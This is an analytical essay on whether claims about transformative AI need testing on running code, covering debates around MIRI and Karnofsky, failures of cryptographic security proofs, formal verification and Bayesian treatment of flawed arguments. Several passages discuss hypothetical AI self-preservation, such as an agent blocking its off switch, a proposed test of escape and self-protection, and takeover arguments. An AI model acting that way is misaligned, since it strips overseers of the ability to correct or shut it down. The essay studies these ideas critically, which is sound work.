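# Whether forecasts of transformative AI need experiments on running code, and what evidence suits claims about future machine ethics

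## What the demand for running code asks, and where it arose

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would have an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. One example would be a system that could do most of a research laboratory's work, and so produce a century's worth of new medicines and machines within a decade. No system has yet had an effect of that size, so people who write about one rely heavily on extending trends, drawing analogies and reasoning from general premises about how a very capable machine would behave. Since about 2010, a number of critics, some of whom build software for a living, have objected that a long chain of reasoning about software probably contains a mistake if nobody has checked it against a working program. They think whoever offers such reasoning should build something, run it and report what happened.

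Many of the claims in dispute are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, how fast it will improve and what it will do. Others belong to machine ethics, the study of how machines make moral judgements and act on them, and of how they should. Two questions in machine ethics are whether a medical chatbot tells a frightened patient the truth and whether it should. The critics seldom separate forecasts from ethical claims, although running the chatbot shows what it tells the patient but not obviously what it should tell her.

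In a formal argument, the conclusion follows mathematically from stated definitions and assumptions. For example, we can define an agent as a program that always picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). We can then assume that the agent scores every outcome in which someone switches it off below every outcome in which it stays on, and that blocking the switch always works and doesn't lower an outcome's score. If someone will otherwise switch the agent off, it will block the switch. Anyone can check this derivation on paper, but doing so doesn't establish whether any real machine fits the definition and assumptions.

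An experiment on running code means building or running a real system and observing behaviour that the experimenter's assumptions did not fix in advance. For example, an experimenter could train a program to collect points in a simulated room, leave an off switch within its reach and record whether it learns to block the switch. If the experimenter had written in a rule to block the switch, the run would show only that the rule works. A forecasting simulation is not an experiment in this sense, because it only computes what the forecaster's assumptions imply. A script that takes an assumed growth rate and prints the year in which AI will match human researchers is running code, but its output cannot show that the growth rate was wrong.

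### How much a test can count for

The Bayes factor is the usual measure of an observation's strength as evidence. It is the probability of the observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To take invented numbers, suppose a researcher gives a probability of 20% to the claim that learning programs of a certain design will block their off switches once they are capable enough. She builds a small one and puts it in the simulated room. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it will block the switch if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if the claim is false. If the program blocks the switch, the Bayes factor is 60/10, or 6. Multiplying her odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is a probability of 60%. If the program does not block the switch, the factor is 40/90, and her probability falls from 20% to 10%.

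Now suppose that the small program is too simple to learn what the switch does. It will leave the switch alone whether or not the claim about more capable programs is true. The Bayes factor is 1, so running the code gives her no evidence about the claim, and her probability stays at 20%.

Some defenders of arguments about AI risk think that the experiments available to them could not have shifted their views much. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argued that the most straightforward way of training transformative AI would probably end with AI taking over. She wrote that it would be extremely valuable to know what observations would count heavily against her view, but she found it hard to describe simple near-term experiments that would move her much, because the models of the day lacked the necessary creativity and awareness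 of their own situation. She instead asked for someone to point out the flaws in the argument. Her claim was about the Bayes factors that experiments on 2022 models could provide, so even if it was right, it may not hold for later models.

Expert scrutiny of an argument also has a Bayes factor. A panel of experts might find no fault in nine out of ten polished arguments for true conclusions and six out of ten for false ones. The panel's approval would then have a factor of 1.5 and would raise the researcher's probability from 20% to about 27%. In these terms, the critics' complaint is that clever people can defend false conclusions nearly as well as true ones, so the fact that an argument survives discussion is weak evidence for its conclusion.

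### From Kruel's question to Karnofsky's review

The demand arose on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, and was directed at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute, whose best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, held that a machine much more intelligent than people might come within the century and would pursue whatever goals its design gave it. It believed the machine would probably destroy everything people care about unless someone worked out in advance how to make those goals "Friendly".

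In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Alexander Kruel (2010) asked the institute's supporters about their probabilities: "where is the data on which you base those estimations?" He wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning and that his trouble might be a lack of education, but the estimates seemed to him to rest only on one another, a "castle in the air". He also objected that people were donating considerable sums even though there was no peer review. He did not call superhuman AI impossible or even unlikely, but he argued that consistent inferences from an unsupported premise are still imagination, and that anyone who bases a movement on such a premise owes evidence for it.

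Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Kruel's post. He suggested comparing a world in which people build AI and it does not rapidly improve itself with one in which it does, and asking which makes more sense. He asked whether Kruel had better data, and said that suspending judgement was not a realistic policy and that difficulty in judging should go into the probability estimate like everything else. This argument has some force, because a donor who refuses to estimate still gives or withholds the money, and so acts as if some estimate were right. But Yudkowsky was explaining what to do without data, which did not answer Kruel's question about where the data was.

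Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build general-purpose systems himself, criticised the institute on different grounds in an October 2010 blog essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He remarked that a proof applies to the real world only through assumptions. The off-switch derivation above, for example, applies to a real machine only if the machine maximises a score, and if the score, the switch and the people near the switch are as the premises describe them. Kruel had doubted the grounds for fear, but Goertzel's remark applies equally to the grounds for reassurance, since a proof that a machine is safe needs its assumptions as much as a proof that it is dangerous.

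Holden Karnofsky took up that side of the matter in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people had repeatedly asked him to evaluate the institute. He declined to recommend it. His first objection was a thought experiment in which the institute has built a machine vastly more intelligent than people and has a formal argument that the machine's goals are Friendly. The institute believes the argument is airtight, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. Karnofsky still put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 90% if the institute switched the machine on.

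Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for that figure. He cited a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who feared that a safety proof would fail as many security proofs in cryptography do, by being mistaken or resting on the wrong definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought this understated the danger. The programmers might fail to capture the values they had in mind, or capture them exactly and find that those values lead to terrible outcomes. Even if the goals were fine, the machine's picture of the world might contain a flaw that showed only after the machine had begun to change things. He believed that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and he objected that the plan would stake everyone's future on an intricate theory "with no experimentation to test the theory first".

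The 90% figure is high for an estimate based on intuition, and the review does not derive it. The objection does not depend on that figure, however. The institute itself says a small error in the goals would probably be fatal, so even a much lower chance of an undetected error would be reason enough to leave the machine off. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, both published replies that year.

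The critics had described the institute's strategy accurately, and the institute did not turn to experiments in response. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion with Karnofsky in October of that year. The strategy was to gather people who could map out the unsolved theoretical problems, and to find the money to fund them. Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems in Friendly AI.

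### Friedenbach's departure and the challenge to show code

By 2015 the complaint had widened to a whole intellectual style. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), Mark Friedenbach announced that he was giving up the reading group he had been running on Yudkowsky's collected essays. He had concluded that the essays taught people to prefer thought experiments to real ones, and that the essays themselves drew definite conclusions from thought experiments alone, on quantum physics and AI in particular. In his view, a good engineer or biologist knows when there is too little information to support any conclusion, and then builds a model and tests it.

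Friedenbach's example of how to do better was research on the danger from asteroids. People did not know the orbits and masses of the objects that cross the Earth's path, so they built telescopes. They did not know what the objects were made of, so they sent probes and collected meteorites. They built ranges for firing high-speed projectiles to learn how much damage an impact would do, and they hit a comet with a probe to learn whether they could push such a body off course. Friedenbach wanted similar experiments on AI to find out how artificial agents form their models of the world, in what language their designers specify their goals, and which methods of confining a system work.

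One reader replied that this was itself an argument by analogy, the habit the essay blamed. The reply is fair, and the analogy is also imperfect. The telescopes were used to observe the asteroids that might hit the Earth, whereas an experiment on a 2015 AI system examined only a possible ancestor of the system people feared. The same reader warned of the streetlight effect, in which researchers study what is easy to test instead of what matters, and pointed out that researchers cannot learn from experiments which hypotheses to test.

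Commenters on the essay also disagreed about whether thought experiments count as evidence. Friedenbach said that they do not. In this view, a thought experiment can show that something is wrong with one's beliefs and should prompt a search for data, but only the data should change those beliefs. Einstein's thought experiments made relativity intelligible, but measurements showed that it was true. Another commenter, who agreed with much of the essay, thought this distinction was too sharp. Picking one hypothesis out of thousands as worth testing already treats it as likelier than the rest, so thinking must shift probabilities, though a well-calibrated person would let it shift them much less than a test would. This second position seems better. It keeps what is right in Friedenbach's complaint by ranking tests above clever arguments, while recognizing that finding a hole in an argument, or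 failing to find one, provides some information.

The sharpest version of the demand comes from a later LessWrong thread. The thread mentions programs that beat human players at Go, so it dates from 2016 or later. A commenter who managed a team writing software for safety-critical systems had read the standard arguments, found them unconvincing, and wrote, "Show me the code." In his experience, people could construct justifications that passed internal review and even persuaded a panel of experts, but then failed in practice. He also said what would change his mind, which few participants in this dispute had done.

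He wanted a general-purpose problem solver built on one of the architectures that AI researchers were developing. He rejected an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power because he took real systems to be patchworks of special-purpose parts and saw no reason to expect them to share its failures. The experimenters should put the system in a simulated environment that was simple but not contrived, and unlike the settings its parts were designed for, so that it would have to use whatever general intelligence it had. They should plant apparent escape routes, unrelated to the task, that would quietly trap a system that tried them. Then they should watch whether it tried to break out and act on its creators by force, when it could simply ask them what they meant, and whether it protected its own existence at any cost. The result had to be repeatable, with a sound technical reason to expect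 the same behaviour in larger and more complex settings. He suspected that the failures would not appear but said he was open to a demonstration.

He dismissed another participant's example, a robot vacuum cleaner that had spread a dog's mess around a house, as a simple machine doing a simple thing. He also didn't count a system that exploits a badly written reward as evidence. He thought this showed only that software has bugs, which engineers know how to handle, while the claim at issue was that an AI would work against its makers and win.

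Most of these terms are clear enough that an experimenter could try to meet them, and whether anyone has done so is a question about later experiments. The exception is the technical reason for expecting the same behaviour in larger systems. An experiment cannot supply this reason, because it is an argument about systems that nobody has yet run. The challenge therefore still requires some reasoning of the kind it was meant to replace, and an experiment can at best reduce how far that reasoning has to extrapolate.

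### The demand as an argument

None of these writers sets the demand out in steps. Put together from what they do say, it runs more or less as follows.

1. Arguments that nobody has tested against a working system are usually wrong somewhere.
2. In software engineering, nobody should rely on a claim about how a program behaves until tests have supported it.
3. Claims about advanced AI are claims about software.
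4. Therefore untested claims about advanced AI deserve little weight.

This argument is looser than it looks, partly because an argument that is "wrong somewhere" can still have a true conclusion. If premise 1 is correct, someone who hears an untested argument should stay close to what she believed before, and the demand for running code has no bearing on what that was. She will still think an AI catastrophe very improbable if she started with that view, and she will still worry if she already saw a new and more intelligent kind of agent as an obvious hazard. Much of the exchange between Kruel and Yudkowsky was about these starting beliefs.

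Premise 2 is a rule about when to rely on something. An engineer may refuse to ship an untested program even if she thinks it is probably fine, because a failure would cost far more than a test. So premises 2 and 3 lead most naturally to a conclusion about what to do, whereas 4 is about what to believe. Only premise 1 directly connects testing with belief.

Premise 3 is true of some claims but not others. The claim that a certain training method produces programs that block their off switches is about software. A forecast that AI will transform the economy by a given date is partly about chip factories, investors and governments, and the claim that a machine ought to tell patients the truth is not about how any program behaves.

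### Three different conclusions

"Little weight" can mean that people should not believe the forecast, should not spend resources on it, or should not switch on a system just because of a proof that it is safe. Critics have moved between these meanings rather freely.

Kruel argued chiefly for the first two, and *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) keeps them separate. Five of its premises concern what he called an intelligence explosion, in which a program improves its own design and each improvement speeds the next. Such fast self-improvement must be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible; it must be the default result of building a general AI; and people must develop such an AI quickly. Physical possibility and economic feasibility differ in practice. Physics permits the production of antimatter, half a gram of which would match the Hiroshima bomb in explosive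 power, but by the figure Kruel cites, making that much would take two billion years.

All five premises have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Kruel gave no figures, but if each premise had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the explosion would have a chance of about 33%. Yudkowsky had said in 2010 that the conclusion rested on many separate lines of reasoning, any one of which would be enough. Separate routes raise the total probability, so two independent routes at 33% each give about 55%. Whether the explosion needs all five premises or could happen by several routes depends on how AI development works, and neither man had data that could settle it. Transformative AI is also a broader category than the explosion, so someone could reject several of the five premises and still expect ordinary engineering to remake the economy over some decades.

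Kruel applied his empiricism to AI itself as well as to the people forecasting it. He argued that discovery depends on experiments and feedback from the world, which more computing power cannot speed up at will. In his view, a machine thinking in isolation could no more produce a scientific revolution than a Babylonian mathematician could if his mind were run on a supercomputer. If he is right, this counts directly against fast self-improvement, whether or not anyone has run any tests, but it is itself an untested claim about advanced AI.

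For the advice about money he granted all five premises and added four more: that the institute could solve the problem of Friendly AI, that its research would not make dangerous AI more likely, that it would not bring about something even worse than extinction, and that now was the time to support it. He showed why the first of these matters with a short calculation. Suppose unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of destroying humanity and some other danger has a 10% chance, with equal harm in either case. If A is the chance of solving the AI problem and B is the chance of solving the other, then work on AI is the better use of money only when 0.6A is greater than 0.1B, that is, when A is more than a sixth of B. A donor could therefore believe the forecast and still give elsewhere. Running code would hardly help such a donor, because the added premises are mostly about an organisation and the difficulty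 of its task.

Friedenbach and the commenter who asked for code both moved directly from doubting the forecast to judging where money and talent should go. Friedenbach sent all his donations to a foundation for research on ageing, and the commenter held that every capable person who worked on AI risk was delaying a technology that could save lives. But if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, it also applies to the benefits of advanced AI, which nobody had tested on running code.

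Karnofsky's objection, by contrast, takes for granted a machine powerful enough to reshape the world, and it becomes stronger the more powerful the machine is. He used the lack of experiments as an argument against switching the machine on rather than against the forecast. He called reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and he declined to fund the institute mainly because of its arguments and its record as an organisation. A reader who accepts his objection has no reason to worry less about advanced AI and some reason to worry more, because the objection removes one of the ways people had hoped to make such AI safe.

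Karnofsky also proposed a tool as an alternative to an agent. An agent works out the best action and carries it out, whereas a tool only displays it, much as a map program suggests a route that the driver may ignore. He thought a very capable tool was possible and would be much safer. He also argued that people could use it to test a proposed set of goals before giving them to any machine that could act on them.

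## How mathematical arguments about real systems go wrong

A mathematical argument about a real system starts from a description of the system, and its conclusion applies to that description. Suppose someone proves that a thief will need about 100 billion guesses, on average, to find a password of eight random lower-case letters. The thief may still read the owner's mail for any of three reasons. The proof may contain a derivation mistake, such as a miscount of the possible passwords. There may be a formalisation error, which means that the theorem proves a different property from the one people care about. The owner wants nobody to read her mail, but the theorem covers only guessing, and a thief might get in through the "forgotten password" page. Or the real system may break an assumption of the theorem, for example, if the owner chose her dog's name instead of random letters.

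Whether a failure counts as a formalisation error or a broken assumption depends partly on what the author wrote down. If the author had written "assume that the login page is the only way in", the thief's use of the "forgotten password" page would have broken an assumption. In practice, the label matters less than whether anyone wrote the condition down, because the owner can check only the conditions she knows about.

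Cryptography, the field in the comparison Karnofsky borrowed from Wei Dai, has a long record of all three failures, because cryptographers prove theorems about systems that other people then try to break. *Technical Perspective*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a security proof in three parts. The cryptographer first defines a security model, which specifies the attacker's goal and what information she can get. The cryptographer then assumes that some well-studied problem, such as factoring a very large number, is too hard to solve in practice. Finally, the cryptographer shows that any method of carrying out the attack could also be used to solve the hard problem. If nobody can solve that problem, no attacker who fits the model can succeed. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who can do or see more than the model allows.

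### Mistakes in the derivation

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, list ten prominent security proofs in which other researchers later found fallacies. All ten concern systems of practical importance, and seven appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. The published explanations of the errors came two to eleven years after the proofs. A longer list covers 35 further types of system. Koblitz and Menezes blame much of this on authors and reviewers rushing to meet conference deadlines, and on proofs usually sitting in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read.

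One example is a flawed security proof for a method of checking digital signatures in batches. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. To save time, a computer can check many signatures together. In one scheme, it multiplies all the signatures, cubes the product, and compares the result with the product of the messages' hashes (numerical fingerprints). To get an unsigned message with hash *h* accepted, an attacker multiplies one genuine signature in the batch by *h*. She then adds three copies of the unsigned message, each with the number 1 as its signature. Cubing multiplies the signature side by *h*³, the three copies multiply the message side by *h*³, and the batch passes. The proof assumed that all the messages in a batch were different, although its own definition of security did not require this.

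That error was fatal to the theorem, but many are not. Koblitz and Menezes single out Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute as the most prolific finder of such flaws. Cryptographers could repair or replace some of the proofs that he and his co-authors showed to be flawed. In another case, the repaired proof guaranteed less security than the original had. Two of the schemes were completely insecure. So a mistake in a derivation removes the support for its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

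These lists also don't provide a failure rate. Koblitz and Menezes, who have criticised the field since 2004, collected failures and didn't count the proofs that held up. There are many proofs, since researchers posted 1,251 papers to a leading cryptography archive in 2018 alone. The record shows that expert review often misses mistakes for years, but not that most unchecked proofs are wrong.

### The SSH proof and the attack it did not cover

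SSH is a protocol for logging in to a distant computer over an untrusted network. It sends data in encrypted packets. Each packet starts with its length, which is also encrypted, and ends with an authentication tag, a code that lets the receiver detect tampering. The receiver has to decrypt the length before it can check the tag, because the length determines how much data to wait for.

The 2002 security proofs for SSH covered modified versions of the protocol, though people sometimes say they proved SSH itself secure. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) called the existing design insecure, proposed several small changes, and proved that the changed versions met strong standards of privacy and integrity. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, cited this work in *The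 Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (2006) as showing how to make SSH provably private.

In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, described an attack that worked roughly as follows:

1. The attacker records an encrypted block from someone's session and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet.
2. The server decrypts the block and reads its first 32 bits as a length.
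3. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time until the server thinks the packet is complete, checks the tag and reports an error.
4. The number of blocks reveals the length the server had read, and from this the attacker can work out 32 bits of the secret text.

OpenSSH, by far the most common version of SSH, rejected implausible lengths, which reduced the chance of recovering 32 bits to about 1 in 262,000 per attempt. A simpler variant of the attack recovered 14 bits about once in 16,000 attempts. Every attempt broke the connection, so the main danger was to programs that reconnect automatically and send the same secret each time. When Albrecht and colleagues tested an unmodified server, several 14-bit attacks succeeded, but no 32-bit attack did in the time they had.

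In the 2002 model, decryption started with a complete packet, an attacker saw only one kind of error message, and there was no length field. A real attacker could deliver a packet piece by piece, tell different errors apart, and use the length field to make the server reveal what it had decrypted. Albrecht and colleagues estimated that one of the versions proved secure in 2002 would be vulnerable to their attack if someone built it into OpenSSH in the obvious way, while three others would resist it. They didn't find a mistake in the derivation. This was a formalisation error, because the theorem covered a weaker attacker than the one SSH users faced.

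In response, Paterson and Watson built a model that included the relevant features of OpenSSH and proved that one of the three resistant versions was secure in it (*Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, 2010). But a scan of the internet in late 2015 found 130,980 OpenSSH servers that were still vulnerable to the 2009 attack (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*).

This case supports the critics who want arguments checked against real systems, because the attack depended on details of OpenSSH's code that the model left out. But SSH had already been in use for years without exposing the flaw, since ordinary users don't send recorded blocks back to a server and measure how it responds. Albrecht and colleagues had to work out where the design was weak before they could write a test that showed the flaw.

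### TLS and Bluetooth

TLS, the successor to an older protocol called SSL, protects passwords and card numbers sent to websites. In *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, Krawczyk (2001) studied the protocol's method of computing an authentication tag first and then encrypting the message and tag together. He showed that this order can be insecure even with a good encryption method. He also proved that it is secure with a common method called CBC mode, and concluded that the implementations then in use were "safe". But he warned that this result was fragile, because a seemingly harmless change to the encryption could break the security.

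Krawczyk's proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a whole number of blocks. Four researchers exposed this formalisation error in 2003 by using the padding to read encrypted text. They sent altered messages and measured how the server rejected them, because it responded differently to bad padding than to a bad tag. The proof also assumed that each packet starts from a fresh random value, but TLS broke that assumption by reusing the end of the previous packet, which a 2011 attack exploited. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), in *Provable Security in the Real World*, judged Krawczyk's proof mathematically correct but said his model did not capture how the protocol works in practice.

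TLS remained vulnerable after the model was repaired. A 2006 version of TLS removed most of the timing difference, and in 2011 cryptographers proved that version secure, provided that a server never reveals why it rejected a message. Two years later, one of those cryptographers and another researcher measured the small timing difference that remained and used it to recover text. Version 1.3, released in 2018, dropped CBC mode.

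When two devices, such as a phone and a headset, connect wirelessly over Bluetooth, they agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with two coordinates. A 2009 security proof assumed that the devices check both coordinates for tampering, but real devices checked only the first. In 2018 two researchers showed that an attacker could change the second coordinate unnoticed and, a quarter of the time, leave both devices with a key of zero. Koblitz and Menezes trace the error to the proof, which treated the points as abstract objects without coordinates.

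Koblitz and Menezes still don't want cryptographers to give up proofs. They think that writing one forces a designer to be precise and complete. A proof also rules out certain kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on other kinds and on the theorem's assumptions. An obstacle in the proof may point to a weakness in the design. They would rather call a proof an "argument", because the word "proof" suggests certainty and discourages outsiders from questioning the result. They also warn that designers sometimes complicate a system just to make a proof work, which can open the system to attacks that the model doesn't cover.

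### Programs that people have proved correct

In formal verification, programmers use software to help prove that a program meets its specification, as in the well-known case of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that even a proof of this kind applies to a model of the machine. Such models usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a row-hammer attack, an attacker changes a cell by repeatedly accessing the memory next to it. This doesn't refute the theorem, but the machine no longer meets its assumptions.

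Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified programs that coordinate several computers over a network. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, and this code did not meet the assumptions that the verified part relied on. Three were in the specifications, which makes them formalisation errors, and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the coordination methods that the proofs covered.

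A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its translation preserves the program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and widely used compilers by generating random C programs with their tool, Csmith, and checking whether the results differed between compilers. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They found errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but about six years of processor time turned up no wrong translations in the verified parts. The other compilers all had errors in the stages that are verified in CompCert, despite having had many users and extensive testing.

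The CompCert result is the best evidence in this area against the idea that a tested program always deserves more trust than a proved one. Testing also depends on an assumption, namely that the program will not meet a situation in use that differs in some important way from the tests. Proof did better with CompCert because people could state almost completely what they wanted, which was for the translated program to behave as the rules of C require of the original, and because nobody was trying to exploit whatever that statement left out. Defining "secure" completely is much harder, and there is a similar difficulty with words such as "safe" in theorems about advanced AI.

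### What a proof checker removes

Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians use in 2026, checks proofs written in a formal language. Its small core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. If Lean accepts a proof, a derivation mistake is very unlikely, because it would require a fault in the core program or an inconsistency in the axioms. Such a checker would have rejected the signature proof at the step that assumed without proof that all the messages were different.

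Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one people needed, or whether a real machine satisfies its assumptions. Krawczyk's theorem would have passed a check even though it left out padding. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the world, and even understanding the statement can take a long time. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach two classes on it.

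Something similar happened with TLS 1.3, whose designers had far more help from proofs than earlier designers. Some researchers had used automated tools to analyse an option that lets two computers start from a shared secret, and others had written proofs by hand. In March 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on this option that makes a computer misidentify what it is connected to. They warned that automated proofs can be incorrect or incomplete if the model leaves out an assumption or if people enter its details wrongly.

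A machine check is still very useful because it lets reviewers examine the definitions and assumptions instead of searching thousands of lines for a bad inference. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, described its proof as leaving attackers and reviewers to examine the assumptions rather than 7,500 lines of code.

### How far a possible flaw should move a belief

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for the chance that an argument is flawed. They were interested in very unlikely disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Let X be the event in question, and let A be the claim that the argument is sound, meaning that it contains none of the three failures. Either A is true or it isn't, so X can happen in only two ways, and their probabilities add up:

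P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The figure at the end of a calculation is only P(X|A). To get P(X), the reader also needs to estimate how likely the argument is to be sound and how likely X would be if it is not.

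Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. The argument has a 0.001 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the chance of disaster is 0.001. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

which is about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. Refining the calculation to give one in a trillion would hardly change the result, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

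Now suppose an argument gives a 0.95 probability that some event will happen. A reader thinks the argument has a 0.6 chance of being sound, and her other evidence gives the event a probability of 0.1 if it is not. Then

P(X) = 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61.

The possible flaw has lowered her estimate from 0.95 to 0.61. More serious doubts about the argument can't lower it below 0.1 unless she also changes her mind about the other evidence. In the physicists' case, the same kind of doubt raised the estimate. A possible flaw moves the estimate towards the one the other evidence supports, which may be higher or lower than the argument's figure, and there is no general reason for it to be zero.

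The formula also shows how much a machine check should change the reader's confidence. Suppose that derivation mistakes account for 0.1 of her 0.4 chance of a flaw, and that Lean then accepts the proof. Ruling out those mistakes raises the chance that the argument is sound from 0.6 to 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If her other estimates stay the same, P(X) rises from 0.61 to about 0.67. Most of her doubt was about the definitions and assumptions, which the check doesn't test.

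Flawed arguments often have true conclusions, as Nandi's cases show, so what one believed before hearing the argument may be a poor estimate of P(X|not A). A cryptographer who hears that a security proof contains a gap may reasonably still think the system is probably secure if many people have tried and failed to break it.

In Karnofsky's thought experiment, a hundred brilliant people have checked an argument that a powerful machine is safe, and he still puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%. If the argument is sound, that chance is close to zero, so almost all of the 90% must come from P(X|not A)P(not A). A product of two probabilities can exceed 0.9 only if each of them does. Karnofsky therefore needed to believe that the argument was more than 90% likely to be flawed and that a flaw was more than 90% likely to be catastrophic. The history of cryptography makes it reasonable to take the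 first possibility seriously, especially when nobody has tested the system under real conditions. But it doesn't supply a failure rate, let alone one above 90%, or show how often a flaw in such a machine's goals would lead to catastrophe.

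## What engineering and computer science accept as validation

The critics assume that nobody should rely on a claim about a program until tests have supported it. Leading computer scientists have often said something similar, but their colleagues have not always followed this rule. Engineers who write aircraft software also rely on claims that no test alone could establish.

### Programs as experiments

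Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research in the 1950s, called computer science "an empirical discipline" in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They considered every new program an experiment that "poses a question to nature". They also pointed out that researchers can inspect a program to see why it behaved as it did, so they may learn a great deal from a few runs. For example, they don't need to build 100 copies of a theorem-proving program to find out that it can't handle the number of possibilities it has to search.

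Newell and Simon also made claims about machines that nobody had built. Their main example was the hypothesis that any machine with general intelligence will turn out to be a system that stores and manipulates symbols, and that people can organise any large enough system of this kind to be generally intelligent. They held that only empirical evidence could support or refute the hypothesis, but that the evidence could be indirect. They compared the hypothesis to plate tectonics, which geologists accepted once it explained many details that fitted together, such as the matching rocks, plants and animals of West Africa and north-eastern South America. By this standard, a forecast of transformative AI needs evidence, but the forecaster does not have to build the AI first.

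In the same year, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that his colleagues often described programs they had not finished. They would explain an impressive design and then admit that only a preliminary version existed. This did lasting damage, because the problem looked solved and a student who finished the job would get little credit. McDermott also objected to researchers giving their routines flattering names. Someone who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may convince himself and his readers that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

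In 1992 David Clark, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, told the Internet Engineering Task Force that its members believed in "rough consensus and running code", which became a motto among internet engineers. The task force's 1996 rules required at least two independent implementations that worked together before a specification could advance beyond the first stage of standardisation. This is a good test because if two teams write programs from the same specification and the programs cannot communicate, the specification is probably ambiguous or incomplete.

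However, a specification usually needs no implementation to enter the first stage, and many widely used protocols have never advanced beyond it. The rule also tests only whether programs work together, and two teams that faithfully follow a flawed specification will both reproduce the flaw. Different versions of SSH, for example, communicated for years while the protocol contained the weakness that Albrecht and colleagues exposed in 2009.

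### How often computer scientists tested their claims

In *Experimental Evaluation in Computer Science* (1995), Walter Tichy, Paul Lukowicz and colleagues measured how well researchers followed the norm. They examined 400 recent research articles, including complete volumes of several computer science journals and a random sample of 50 articles the Association for Computing Machinery published in 1993. For comparison, they also examined a journal of optical engineering and one on neural computation. They sorted the articles by type, because a paper that proves a theorem does not need an experiment in the way a paper proposing a new system does. Then they measured how much of each article dealt with experimental evaluation.

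| Articles that needed experimental evaluation | Had none | Devoted at least a fifth of their space to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of computer science | 40% | about 30% |
| Software engineering journals | 50% | about 20% |
| Optical engineering | 15% | almost 70% |
| Neural computation | 12% | almost 70% |

The space a paper gives to an experiment is a crude measure of the experiment's value, and the figures are three decades old. But a paper with no evaluation at all is easy to recognise, and the gap between the fields is large. Tichy and colleagues thought the lack of evaluation was a serious weakness of computer science, so they accepted the norm of evaluating claims and were complaining that others ignored it.

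The survey is therefore of only limited use in defending untested arguments about AI. It shows that referees in computer science regularly accepted untested claims, though not that they were right to do so. Their practice makes it misleading to present the demand for running code as a rule that everyone else in the field obeys.

### What a program's record can show

A few runs may be enough to show that a program fails. For some programs, people need to know that failures are very rare, which is much harder to show. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours.

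Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. To find out which rates a failure-free test makes implausible, we can look for the rate at which the program would have had only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

If a program runs for T hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/T per hour, because a program with a higher rate would fail during such a test more than 95% of the time. A thousand hours without failure gives a bound of three failures per thousand hours. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

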